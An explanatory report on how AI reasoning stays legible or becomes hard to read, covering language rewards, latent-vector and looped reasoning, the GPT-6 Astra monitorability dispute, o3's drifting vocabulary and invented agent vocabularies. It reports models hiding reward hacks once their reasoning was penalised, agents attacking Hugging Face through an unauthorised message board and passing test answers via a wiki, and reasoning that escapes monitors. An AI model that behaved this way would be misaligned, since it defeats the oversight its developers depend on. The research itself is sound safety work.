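Guo and colleagues added this language reward to the reward for accuracy. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and the model's reasoning is 80% English. Changing to pure English raises the language reward by 0.2, so training favors the change unless it lowers the chance of a right answer by more than 20 percentage points. That would be strong pressure, but they found only a slight loss of accuracy. They trained a smaller model with and without the language reward, and the version with it scored about the same in mathematics and slightly lower in coding. The version without it increasingly mixed languages as training went on.

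R1 scored higher than R1-Zero on AIME 2024, 79.8% to 71.0%. But R1 had also learned from thousands of worked examples, so the comparison doesn't rule out that making reasoning readable lowers accuracy.

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss in *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning*. They took a model that reasons in both Chinese and English and blocked it from choosing tokens in one of the two languages. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell by 5.6 percentage points, or 28 of the 500 competition problems. They also trained a small classifier to predict whether switching languages at a given point would help. Guiding the model with this classifier raised accuracy by 2.92 points, so some of the model's own switches must have been unhelpful.

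The two results may differ because R1 learned to reason under its restriction, whereas the bilingual model was suddenly blocked from using words it was about to produce. *When Models Reason in Your Language* (Qi, Chen and colleagues, 2025) supports this explanation. Prompts that forced models to reason in the user's language made the reasoning easier to read but lowered accuracy. Training on just 100 examples recovered part of the lost accuracy.

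These experiments measure what a model loses when it can use only some of the words people know. None of them made the model reason without words. Chinese is a human language too, and a reader who knows both languages can follow a chain of thought that mixes them.

### Solutions that a weaker model can check

An older experiment trained a model to write solutions that were easy to check, which requires more than familiar words. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI had a strong model write solutions to grade-school mathematics problems and a much smaller model judge whether each solution was right. The strong model was rewarded for convincing the small model, with correct solutions when it played a "helpful" prover and with wrong ones when it played a "sneaky" prover. Between rounds, the researchers retrained the small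 model on both kinds of solution. Without the sneaky role, the helpful prover might have learned to use any trick that convinced the small model.

As training went on, people with little time to check the solutions judged the helpful prover's work more accurately and the sneaky prover's work less accurately. When OpenAI instead trained a model only to get answers right, people made nearly twice as many mistakes checking its solutions as they had checking solutions from less heavily trained models.

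Training for checkable solutions gained only about half as much accuracy as training for correct answers alone, a difference Kirchner and colleagues call a "legibility tax". The figure is weak evidence about vocabulary, though, because a solution can use only common words and still skip the step that a weak reader needs. The experiment also predates models that write long private reasoning before a separate answer. Such a model could reason in any form and then write a clear solution, which would avoid much of the accuracy loss but leave the reasoning itself unchecked.

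### Replacing prose with 64 new tokens

*Thinking Without Words* (Ramji, Naseem and Fernandez Astudillo, 2026) describes a method called Abstract Chain-of-Thought, which replaces a model's reasoning in words with a string of new tokens. The three IBM researchers added 64 meaningless tokens, labeled A, B, C and so on, to a model's vocabulary and trained it to write up to 128 of them before answering in ordinary words. In their illustration, eight steps of algebra about a car journey become a string of 13 tokens that begins C, AE, F.

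The new tokens start with random embeddings, so the model has to learn a use for them. Training begins with examples that contain a question, written reasoning and an answer. The researchers insert a run of new tokens, at first chosen at random, between the reasoning and the answer. They then apply a mask, which controls which earlier positions each position can use. The new tokens can use both the question and the written reasoning, but the answer can use only the question and the new tokens. Anything the answer gains from the written reasoning therefore has to pass through the vectors at the new tokens' positions, and a longer run of tokens can carry more.

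The next step, self-distillation, prepares the model to answer without written reasoning, since it won't have any in use. The researchers delete the written reasoning, have the model produce new tokens from the question alone, and train it on those tokens followed by the correct answer. They run the masked step and self-distillation three times. From the second round on, the model also chooses the tokens in the masked step.

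In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each question, each with its own string of new tokens, and another language model scores the answers. Training increases the probability of the tokens and answers from attempts that scored above the average for that question, with a penalty for moving too far from the model's starting behavior.

The preparation was essential, apparently because the model needed written reasoning to learn how to work without it. With reinforcement learning alone, Qwen3-8B, a Chinese model with eight billion parameters, scored 82.0% on MATH-500, slightly below its 82.4% before any of this training.

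The table compares the finished method with the same model trained to reason in ordinary writing, using examples and reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval gives the model general requests and measures how often a judge prefers its replies. HotpotQA asks questions that require facts from several documents, and GPQA-Diamond asks graduate-level science questions. The token counts include both the reasoning and the answer.

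| Test | Written reasoning: score | Tokens | New tokens: score | Tokens | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 92.6 | 1,671 | 90.8 | 144 | 11.6 times |
| AlpacaEval | 58.4 | 496 | 60.8 | 225 | 2.2 times |
| HotpotQA | 58.1 | 735 | 58.8 | 171 | 4.3 times |
| GPQA-Diamond | 51.5 | 1,382 | 50.5 | 174 | 7.9 times |
| AIME 2025 | 25.6 | 9,343 | 24.4 | 3,438 | 2.7 times |

The scores are close throughout, and two smaller models gave similar results on the first three tests. But the model could write at most 128 new tokens, so more than 3,300 of its 3,438 tokens on AIME, the hardest test, must have been ordinary text in the answer. It probably still did much of its working on that test in words.

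The written reasoning in this comparison was also weaker than the best available. Ramji and colleagues switched off Qwen3's "thinking mode", in which it reasons at length, to keep the comparison controlled. Qwen's developers report that the same model scores about 67% on AIME 2025 with that mode on, compared with 25.6% here. The new tokens matched moderately good written reasoning on these tests, but the tests don't show whether they could match the best.

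The new tokens do seem to help. Shuffling them lowered the MATH-500 score by 7.8 points, to about where the model had started, while shuffling parts of the written reasoning lowered the score by 11 points. Given a row of identical "pause" tokens instead, the model scored only 78.6%, so extra room to compute wasn't enough by itself. The comparison lacks a control model that gets the same reinforcement learning but answers directly, so we can't tell how much of the final improvement came from the tokens and how much from better-trained answers.

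The model also used the tokens equally often at the start, but during reinforcement learning it came to use F far more than the others, and the final frequencies roughly followed a power law. Word frequencies in human languages do too, with the second most common word appearing about half as often as the most common. Ramji and colleagues take this pattern as a sign that the model had learned meaningful concepts that it reuses. The pattern alone is weak evidence for that, because typing letters and spaces at random also produces "words" whose frequencies follow a power law, as the psychologist George Miller showed in 1957.

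### Feeding vectors back

Abstract Chain-of-Thought still makes the model choose from a list, whereas its best-known predecessor, Coconut, feeds vectors back into the model. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024) introduced Coconut in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*. They started with a small model, GPT-2, that had learned from written reasoning. They replaced the first written step with a few vectors, then the first two, and continued until no written steps remained.

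On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Coconut got 34.1% right with about 8 tokens per problem, while written reasoning got 42.9% right with 25. On ProsQA, a logic test in which the model must find a route through a network of statements, Coconut got 97.0% right and written reasoning got 77.5%. The ProsQA result fits the theorems showing that a model can use vectors to explore many routes at once, although later work gives reason to doubt that trained models do this.

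Arithmetic remains a weak point when models reason in vectors instead of words. *OneLatent* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compresses a model's written reasoning into a single vector. The researchers printed each chain of thought as an image, ran it through a network that reads text in images, and trained the model to reproduce the resulting vector. Across five tests, average output fell from 74.62 tokens to 6.78, and average accuracy fell by 2.21%. Most of that loss came from tests heavy in arithmetic, while the model scored 97.8% on ProsQA, which asks it to choose between two categories. One wrong digit makes a sum wrong, so a slightly imprecise intermediate result does more damage in arithmetic than in a choice between two categories.

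It is also harder to train a model to reason in vectors than in words. In *RuPLaR*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that Coconut's final vectors don't resemble the embeddings a model normally receives as input. Their method instead uses weighted averages of ordinary embeddings. For the step 20 × 1.20 = 24, for example, the vector might mix the embeddings for "20", "×", "1.20" and "24", with most of the weight on "24". They report 11.1% higher accuracy than existing latent methods, using only two or three vectors per problem, though this doesn't by itself close the gap with written reasoning.

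### Shorter reasoning and stronger reasoning

In most of these results, the model gets about as many answers right as before but uses fewer tokens. *OneLatent* combines accuracy and length in a single score, dividing percent accuracy by the number of output tokens. The two measures need to stay separate because this score can favor a much less accurate model. A model that answers in one token and is right 20% of the time scores 20, while a model that writes 75 tokens and is right 90% of the time scores 1.2.

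Fewer tokens don't always mean less computation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Introducing Inkling 2 Mini* (2026) describes a looped transformer, which runs its middle layers three times for every token. The model has 3.4 billion active parameters, but repeating those layers raises the effective number used per token to 5.4 billion, 59% more. By that measure, looping saves computation only if it makes the model's reasoning more than 37% shorter than it would be with a single pass.

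Looping can also increase what a model can do between one token and the next. Researchers measure this by having a model answer without a chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports the result as a time horizon, which is roughly how long people take on problems that the model solves half the time. Redwood timed people who had a calculator, pencil and paper. Where it lacked human data, it used a language model's estimates.

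Thinking Machines Lab tested a research model that can run with different numbers of loops. Its time horizon without written reasoning rose from 16 seconds with one pass to 37 seconds with three. On a test of step-by-step reasoning, it kept improving up to ten loops, twice as many as it had trained with. More loops did not improve its results on tests of factual knowledge. With written reasoning, its chain of thought got shorter as loops were added but stayed legible. A horizon of 37 seconds is a real gain, but it is far short of the hours of work that current models do with written reasoning and tools.

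On some puzzles, much more looping helps. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (2026) reports that later loops in such models can overwrite correct deductions and undo finished solutions. The paper adds a trained connection that controls which earlier results to keep and how much of each update to apply. With it, a tiny model of seven million parameters solved 97.9% of the very hard Sudoku puzzles in a test set, and it continued to improve beyond 20,000 steps. On ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles with unfamiliar rules, it solved only 13.6%, even with two attempts at each. The results show that long reasoning without words can work on a problem like Sudoku, which has a few fixed rules, but most requests to a chatbot are not like that.

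### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

Looping became a public controversy on September 1, 2026, when The Information published *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns*. The article reported that OpenAI had used looping, also called recurrent depth, in its forthcoming model GPT-6 Astra. According to Hashim, the claim came from an anonymous source with knowledge of Astra's development. The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said that, if the report was true, this "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

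OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", but he didn't deny that Astra uses recurrence. Depth is the number of operations a model can do in sequence before it has to write a token. For example, a network with 40 layers that runs the middle 20 three times has the depth of an 80-layer network. GPT-4, a model from 2023, could do little before writing a token, so if Astra is at most twice as deep, it presumably still has to write down much of its reasoning.

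His figure didn't satisfy the critics. Hashim explains that some think no company should weaken monitoring for the sake of performance, because even a small step breaks a useful norm. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, Kahn (2026) reports that several experts worried less about Astra itself than about competitors copying the technique and taking it further. A developer with a looped model can also try running it with more loops, which is much easier than building a deeper network. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, gave Kahn a practical reason for concern. When OpenAI's models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face in July, investigators relied on the models' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

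The factor of two also limits depth rather than ability, because a better-trained network can do more with the same number of layers. Pachocki made much the same point a few days later in his essay *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026), where he wrote that OpenAI's ability to rely on monitoring written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". He didn't list recurrence among the causes. He blamed improved pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text), which makes models much smarter without any written reasoning. He added that models were getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and that reasoning increasingly blends with messages and tool use that developers have to supervise.

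*Astra is hard to monitor*, a blog post on OpenAI's published tests of Astra, says that monitoring the model's chain of thought is substantially less effective than it was for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can do more without writing out its reasoning and has more control over what it writes. OpenAI attributes this to greater general capability, but the post doubts that explanation.

Critics also wanted more information. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, notes that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 paper in which Korbak and colleagues asked developers to report on monitorability. On September 10, Redwood Research, in *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), urged companies to publish evidence of how each architecture and training method affects monitorability.

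Some of this evidence comes from OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), published in November with Pachocki among its authors. It found that models reason better without writing when pretraining has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. Both sides therefore have some support, since monitoring would be getting harder even if nobody used loops, as Pachocki had said, but architecture matters too. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives more evidence for the effect of pretraining and calls on all the leading companies to publish comparable figures.

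A developer can keep a model's reasoning in clear English with little loss of accuracy and still see less of how the model reaches its answers, because it does more of its reasoning before it writes anything. This makes it harder to state what is lost by requiring familiar words as a single number.

### A penalty that changed the wording

Developers can also lose sight of a model's reasoning by trying to improve it. For example, Dragan and Popa (2026) report in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* that in one training run at Google, a penalty meant to stop a model from taking shortcuts accidentally applied to its chain of thought as well. A shortcut is a way of earning the reward without doing the task, such as writing code that recognizes the test cases and returns the expected answers.

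Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) analyzes the run, which was small and not part of any released model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the main figures. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the model's reasoning. But features of its solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before.

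A rough calculation shows how misleading the model's wording became. Suppose the model took 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 1,260 at the end, in line with the 26% increase. Shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. Someone who counted suspicious words would have seen a 61% improvement while unmentioned shortcuts quadrupled. The model still acknowledged most of its shortcuts, but apparently in fewer or milder words. The estimate is rough because the features suggest shortcuts but don't confirm them.

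The model could avoid the penalty either by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer writing about them. As long as an undetected shortcut still earned reward, only the second option preserved that reward. DeepSeek's language reward doesn't directly create this problem. A model can satisfy it by writing "hard-code the expected output" in English instead of Chinese, and a reader learns just as much. Rules about wording are therefore riskier when they target particular thoughts than when they only specify a language.

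This is also why OpenAI tries not to supervise its models' reasoning. Korbak and colleagues explain that when training rewards only the final result, it shapes the chain of thought indirectly. The reasoning can then reveal things the model has learned not to show in its answers, such as an intention to misbehave. According to Pachocki, OpenAI hid the reasoning of o1-preview, its first reasoning model, from users mainly to avoid pressure to make the reasoning presentable.

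Accidental penalties don't always do as much damage. OpenAI found that it too had graded some models' reasoning by mistake, and concluded that this was unlikely to have had substantial effects. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* says that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the incident would otherwise have raised. The harm a penalty does probably depends on how often it applies and how easily the model can keep its reward while changing only what it writes.

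Anwar and colleagues propose an extra stage of training that rewards reasoning for helping a reader predict the model's output, rather than for its wording. If the output contains a shortcut, mentioning it in the reasoning makes the output easier to predict. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, including one trained to compress its reasoning and one trained against a monitor, and monitoring improved in every case. The objective doesn't require ordinary English, though, so a model could in principle satisfy it with reasoning that is informative only to itself.

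## How does a model's vocabulary change when nothing holds it to ordinary usage?

Training that rewards only right answers doesn't penalize strange words in a model's reasoning as long as the answer is right. The reasoning of o3, a model OpenAI released in 2025, became so strange that some passages hardly resemble English. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organization that tests models for deceptive behavior, found one containing the words "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade".

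### Odd words in o3's reasoning

Researchers compared o3's word use with ordinary text, and *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes some of their figures. On science questions, o3 used "marinade" 8,344 times as often as people do. It used "overshadow" up to 60,000 times as often.

The ratios are so large partly because people rarely use these words. Suppose, for illustration, that people write "marinade" once in a million words. Then o3 would have written it about once in 120 words. If people write it once in ten million words, o3 would have written it about once in 1,200. Even at the lower rate, it would turn up in many long chains of thought that have nothing to do with cooking.

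In tests of o3's honesty, where it might expect someone to check its reasoning, the ratio for "marinade" was lower, at 6,943. If o3 were using such words to hide its thoughts, it should have used them more in those tests. 1a3orn also sees no easy way for a model to learn to hide its thoughts like this unless training penalizes the content of its reasoning, which most developers try to avoid.

Other words changed less conspicuously. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) tracks the vocabulary of an early version of o3 through part of its reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The model rarely used "watchers", "scoreboard" or "aggregator" at first. Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to whatever might be checking or grading it rather than to anything in the task. This gradual change in the meaning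 of existing words is called semantic drift.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these terms only after reading much of the reasoning by hand. The word "illusions" is easy to notice when it is repeated ten times, but a program searching the reasoning for "grader" would have missed "scoreboard".

"Watchers" is still close to its dictionary meaning, but "Redwood" has moved further from its original one. In the five tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined, the model wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI", and it seemed to use the name for nearly anything to do with AI safety or evaluation. A reader who knows of Redwood Research would think the model was mistaken about who had written the test, and it may have been, but the name may instead have become a common noun, as "hoover" has in Britain. The evaluation group METR noticed that GPT-5, a later OpenAI model, also attributed its tests to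 outside organizations such as Redwood Research.

The runs of repeated words seem to have a different origin. Bronson Schoen has since said that they come almost entirely from o3's later safety training, and that the earlier version's vocabulary drifted without such extreme repetition. The finding surprised him. Safety training included examples of reasoning for the model to imitate, which one might expect to make its own reasoning tidier.

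### A garbled model or a garbled copy?

For a time, results from DeepSeek-R1 seemed to show that the problem extended well beyond OpenAI's models. In *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), Arun Jose gave R1 100 graduate-level science questions, three times each, and had GPT-4o score how hard its reasoning was to read. The average score was 4.30, and the paper reported that 29.4% of the responses scored above 7. Some contained gibberish such as "Mom likes y'all base abstracts". These results were hard to reconcile with the 99.2% legibility score that Emmons and colleagues had given the same model.

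Anyone can download R1, so many companies run copies of it and sell access. One of them, Targon, had handled all of Jose's questions. The blogger nostalgebraist suspected that a badly configured server had produced the gibberish, and reports a test of this in *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*. The test used Jose's code to send the same questions to another company, Novita. The average score fell to 2.30, and no response scored above 5. GPT-4o's explanations for the three scores of 5 cited confusing chemical notation, repetition and unclear phrasing.

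Jose had earlier noticed that some companies' copies were legible, and he thought those were copies whose numbers had been rounded to save memory. But as far as nostalgebraist could tell, Targon and Novita both rounded to the same precision. Novita's copy was also more accurate, with 40.5% of its answers fully correct and 28.8% wrong, against 36.6% and 40.3% for Targon's. On the questions where Targon's reasoning had been least legible, Targon was wrong 78% of the time and Novita 48%. This comparison somewhat favors Novita, because the questions were chosen for how badly Targon's copy had behaved. But Novita's copy was also more accurate overall, and a faulty server would explain both the gibberish and the mistakes.

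Jose found this convincing. He replied that bad server setups had contaminated his results, that the paper didn't support some of its claims, and that he should have checked each company's copy for accuracy first. He had also heard that GPT-4o gave bad scores to some reasoning that was legible but hard to follow.

He still thought that garbled reasoning might help a model, though less than clear reasoning would. In a larger test, with 100 responses to each of 100 questions, he had found very little overall connection between legibility and accuracy. nostalgebraist accepted the distinction but suspected that Targon's gibberish contributed almost nothing. The re-run removes most of the evidence that R1 reasons illegibly. It doesn't affect the evidence about o3, because OpenAI worked on that study itself and no outside company's copy was involved.

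### Shorthand, habit or accident

An odd word might persist because it helps the model reason, as a good abbreviation does. 1a3orn looked for signs of this in DeepSeek V3.2, a later model trained with a penalty for long reasoning. The model had to work out the order of events named after animals. As its reasoning went on, it dropped words like "is" and "are", left out spaces and shortened the animals' names.

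The shortened names often saved no tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, while "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. "Cat" and "Ct" are both one. A passage in this shorthand took 92 tokens, but only 89 when 1a3orn wrote the words out in full. Shortening "Dog" to "Dg" saves a keystroke only for someone typing, so 1a3orn concludes that V3.2 was imitating the notes people make when they work quickly.

The stray Chinese in models' English reasoning supports this conclusion, because it sometimes contains typing errors. In one example, a model wrote 也不知到 instead of 也不知道, "don't know either". The last characters are both pronounced *dào*, and people who type Chinese by sound easily pick the wrong one.

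But human notes don't explain "illusions illusions marinade". 1a3orn suggests that some of o3's words may be leftovers of training that do nothing. Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful attempt, including words that didn't contribute. Suppose a model tries a problem eight times and succeeds twice. If both successful attempts happen to contain a stray "disclaim", and only one of the six failures does, training will make "disclaim" a little more likely. Over many problems, such accidents should roughly cancel out if the word has no connection with success, but not if the model tends to produce the word just after it has reasoned well.

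Meta observed something similar in CWM, a coding model, according to a passage quoted in the discussion of 1a3orn's post. Gibberish usually earned lower rewards, so it became rarer early in reinforcement learning. Later it could become more common again, because some attempts containing it succeeded and training reinforced them.

Repetition might also help the model drop an unproductive line of thought by pushing it far enough back in the context that the model stops continuing it. In another of o3's chains of thought, a long run of repeated words ends with "Ok I'm going insane. Let's step back", and the model then returns to the question. 1a3orn also considers whether the nonsense appears when two learned habits conflict. If so, it should be most common on unfamiliar kinds of question.

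Finally, words may drift without any benefit, as speech on an isolated island changes over the centuries. In that case, making a model use ordinary language shouldn't lower its accuracy. But DeepSeek's language reward lowered accuracy slightly, so 1a3orn doubts that such drift is the whole explanation.

Researchers could test some of these ideas by deleting the odd words partway through a chain of thought. Accuracy should fall sharply if the words are useful shorthand, fall somewhat if they serve as a pause, and hardly change if they are leftovers. But accuracy might also fall simply because the model has always reasoned with those words. A similar test showed that the deliberately trained tokens of Abstract Chain-of-Thought contribute to performance. Outsiders can't run such a test on o3 because OpenAI keeps the model's weights private.

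### Is drift the default?

In an online exchange, Schoen argued that training on answers alone will by default make the meanings of a model's words drift. He expects the result to resemble his own hurried notes, which are in English but which other people probably couldn't read, rather than an alien language or endless repetition. His main evidence is that o3's terms changed before safety training. He also cites R1-Zero's hard-to-read reasoning and the gibberish in Meta's model.

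nostalgebraist regards o3 as an outlier. Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek's models and several others reason in something much closer to ordinary English. Some of them are more capable than o3, and some probably had much more reinforcement learning.

Schoen replied that the developers of the legible models may have trained the reasoning to be readable. Anthropic, for example, used to train its models' reasoning directly, and its later models first learned from reasoning written by the earlier ones. DeepSeek gave R1 readable examples because R1-Zero had been hard to follow. nostalgebraist objected that this makes Schoen's claim very hard to test, since illegible models count as evidence for it but legible ones never count against it. Training a model's reasoning also has unpredictable effects, and it apparently made o3's less legible.

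1a3orn objects that the odd words in the reasoning of o3, GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max may not be three separate cases. METR's excerpts from the two later models contain some of the same words as o3's reasoning. If OpenAI trained those models partly on o3's reasoning, as 1a3orn guesses, the odd words in all three come from one accident. 1a3orn had also suspected that the published examples were one-in-a-thousand curiosities, but withdrew that claim after seeing how common the words were.

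Schoen has shown that drift can happen in a major company's training run without anyone intending it. His claim that drift happens by default has much less support. The main problem DeepSeek reported with R1-Zero was that it mixed languages, and words can keep their usual meanings when languages are mixed. A better test would be to train two copies of the same model, one with and one without training on its reasoning, and track what particular words refer to, as Schoen and Nitishinskaya did for o3.

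OpenAI's later models don't show a steady return to ordinary English. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, Apollo Research found that tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. The foreign words often made sense in context, and they were more frequent when the reasoning had broken down into repetitive loops. Mixing in foreign words is a different oddity from writing "marinade". Two published chains of thought from GPT-5.2 contain none of o3's strange words, but two examples are too few to show how common such words are.

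### Agents that learn from each other

When a model reasons alone, no one else has to understand its words. When agents write to each other, an invented word is useful only if another agent understands it, just as the students describing tangrams could shorten a name only once their partner had understood it. But agents can understand each other's invented words even when a human reader can't.

In 2017, Facebook researchers had bots negotiate with each other. Baronchelli (2026) recalls in *Neuralese in plain English* that when both bots learned from the exchange, they began to diverge from human language. The researchers therefore let only one bot learn, so that it had to bargain with a fixed partner trained on human dialogue.

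The episode became notorious as a story about bots inventing a "secret language". Kahn (2026) reports in *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* that a former Facebook researcher saw the same alarm in early 2026 over Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Some news accounts suggested that agents there were asking for an encrypted channel that people couldn't observe.

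More recent experiments give language models an explicit reason to agree on words. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes one by Ashery and colleagues, in which two agents at a time each chose one of ten names. Both gained 100 points if their choices matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents choosing at random would have matched one time in ten and lost 35 points per round on average. Each agent remembered only its last five rounds and couldn't see what the whole group was doing, yet the populations reliably settled on a single name.

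The winning name varied between runs, but the groups favored certain names even when individual agents had no such preference. In a later study with pairs of competing words, Flint and colleagues found that interaction could strengthen, create or reverse an agent's preference. They also simulated much larger populations and found that, above a certain size, every population that reached agreement chose the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the words. Testing one agent alone therefore doesn't reveal which words a group will adopt.

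In Baronchelli and colleagues' guessing game, groups of ten agents had to find words for six identical objects, so they had no natural reason to choose one word over another. Agents running on Qwen called the objects "red", "green" and so on, although nothing in their input mentioned color.

The researchers then repeated the game with 20 new populations. Over the last 20 rounds, pairs of agents from the same population chose matching words for an object 63% of the time, compared with 16% for pairs from different populations. Because the objects are identical, there is no obvious way to match one population's objects to another's, so the researchers chose the pairing that produced the most agreement. Two populations that used the same six words for their six objects would therefore have agreed about as often as members of one population, even if they had assigned the words differently. The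 low figure suggests that the populations had settled on different sets of words, or at least used them in different ways.

In this game "red" works like a person's name. It picks out one object for the agents who have played together, without describing it. A person who reads "choose the red one" will understand the sentence and look for a red object that isn't there. With a made-up word like "blick", the reader would at least know there was something to learn, which is the advantage that "anode" had over "pole". The message would satisfy a rule requiring ordinary tokens or clear English, but a reader who hasn't seen the earlier rounds can't predict from it which object the other agent will choose. Human speakers do this too, as when a family calls a room "the blue room" long after someone has painted it white.

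### Names that spread among agents

In September 2026 the start-up Emergence published a study of agents in eight small simulated towns. Fernández de Lis (2026) reports in *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* that the experiment ran for 16 days and that in some towns up to half of the messages were indecipherable. According to the headline, the agents had invented a language to keep humans out. Euronews ran a similar headline, *AI chatbots developed a secret language that baffled humans, study says* (2026).

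*AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow* (Downes, 2026) quotes a line from the towns about "a paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time". *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems* (Baronchelli, 2026) reports that agents in one town called independent reviewers "cold hands", so the line presumably means that a paper went through three independent reviews and became more candid after each. In another town, "the ledger remembers" meant that past actions would count against you.

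"Cold hands" is mostly understandable once someone explains it, so a count of indecipherable messages depends heavily on how much the reader already knows. Baronchelli points out that nobody has shown that the agents invented a whole language or meant to hide anything. Some messages were compressed, some relied on shared metaphors, and some used technical jargon that didn't clearly refer to anything. Nobody had told the agents to invent expressions or rewarded them for doing so.

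Each town also ran only once. Downes reports that agents developed less slang in towns that mixed different companies' models. That would make sense if those models had fewer habits in common, but single runs can't establish it. Researchers need repeatable experiments, and Schmidt Sciences' *AI Agents Evolve Their Own Languages* (2026) introduces GlossoGen, a platform for running them.

Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, tracked new names through 2,557,395 messages from eight simulated towns, 40 simpler grid worlds and Moltbook. The agents coined many names in every setting, but few became shared. An agent was more likely to adopt a name it had been exposed to, and adoption was highest near the agent that had coined it. This doesn't prove that exposure causes adoption, because nearby agents may also be doing the same work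 and need the same words. In the towns and on Moltbook, shorter names were more successful, as one would expect if agents adopt names to save effort.

Better evidence about exposure comes from a public wiki, because its records show what each agent could see before it wrote. In June 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing discovered that they could edit the wiki and used it to pass each other answers. Each agent lasted about an hour and remembered nothing afterwards. De Marzo, Alboré and Garcia (2026), in *Copying explains the collective behavior of AI agents in the wild*, examined 17 cases in which two forms competed, such as "R4" and "#4" for the fourth round of a test. They describe an agent's chance of writing form A as

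P(A) = μ_A + (1 − μ_A − μ_B) × ρ

where ρ is the share of A among the uses already on the page. The two μ's are the chances that an agent writes A when it sees only B, and B when it sees only A. Agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" about 5% of the time. If the opposite chance is 4% (an assumed figure), an agent that sees "R4" in 80% of cases will write it with a probability of 0.05 + 0.91 × 0.8, or about 78%.

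When the page and the wiki's other recent edits favored different forms, agents followed the page 72% of the time. As a result, each page became fairly consistent, but pages differed from one another. The pages preserved the conventions, so agents didn't have to remember or negotiate them. De Marzo and colleagues note that this makes such a group easy to steer, because whoever writes first sets the wording for those who come later.

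A group's vocabulary can also change even if no member's vocabulary does. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, compared word frequencies in 42 Moltbook forums. The average difference between two forums rose from 0.39 to 0.52 over about four months, on a scale where 0 means identical frequencies. Yet agents that stayed a long time didn't come to write more alike. Newcomers tended to join forums whose language already resembled their own, and those that fitted in stayed active longer. The measure would also rise if forums came to discuss different subjects, so it isn't evidence that any word changed meaning.

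Some names get part of their meaning from tools that agents build. In one simulated town, agents used "clean null" for a claim that someone had tested properly and found to have no effect. According to Baronchelli, an agent then built a grading tool that could return the result CLEAN_NULL. A statistician could guess roughly what that meant, but would have to examine the tool to learn its criteria for a proper test. Agents in the towns built 50 tools that others could call by name, and 29 of these were each used by at least eight of a town's ten agents.

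Names had practical consequences in the attack on Hugging Face too. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they weren't supposed to use. Baronchelli reports that the name RESETWATCH first appeared in one agent's message about a reset. A second agent then used it to name a system that recorded each reset of their environment. Agents also wrote HOLD and VETO to try to pause or block actions involving shared infrastructure. Both are ordinary English words, but an investigator would have to check what the other agents did next to learn whether a HOLD was a request or an order.

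## Can reasoning in learned tokens or vectors be translated back into words?

An investigator who doesn't know what HOLD means to a group of agents can at least see the word and watch what happens next. A model that reasons in vectors leaves no text, so the investigator needs a translation. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) tests how well translation works for two methods of latent reasoning, Coconut and CODI. Coconut feeds vectors back into the model. CODI trains a model to solve problems both in writing and in vectors, and pushes its internal vector at one key token to be the same either way.

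They applied both methods to GPT-2 Small (124 million parameters) and a Llama model (one billion parameters). Each model used six vectors per problem. The arithmetic problems came from GSM8k-Aug, an enlarged version of GSM8K. The logic puzzles came from ProsQA and PrOntoQA, two similar sets about made-up categories such as "yumpus".

### Does the model need its vectors?

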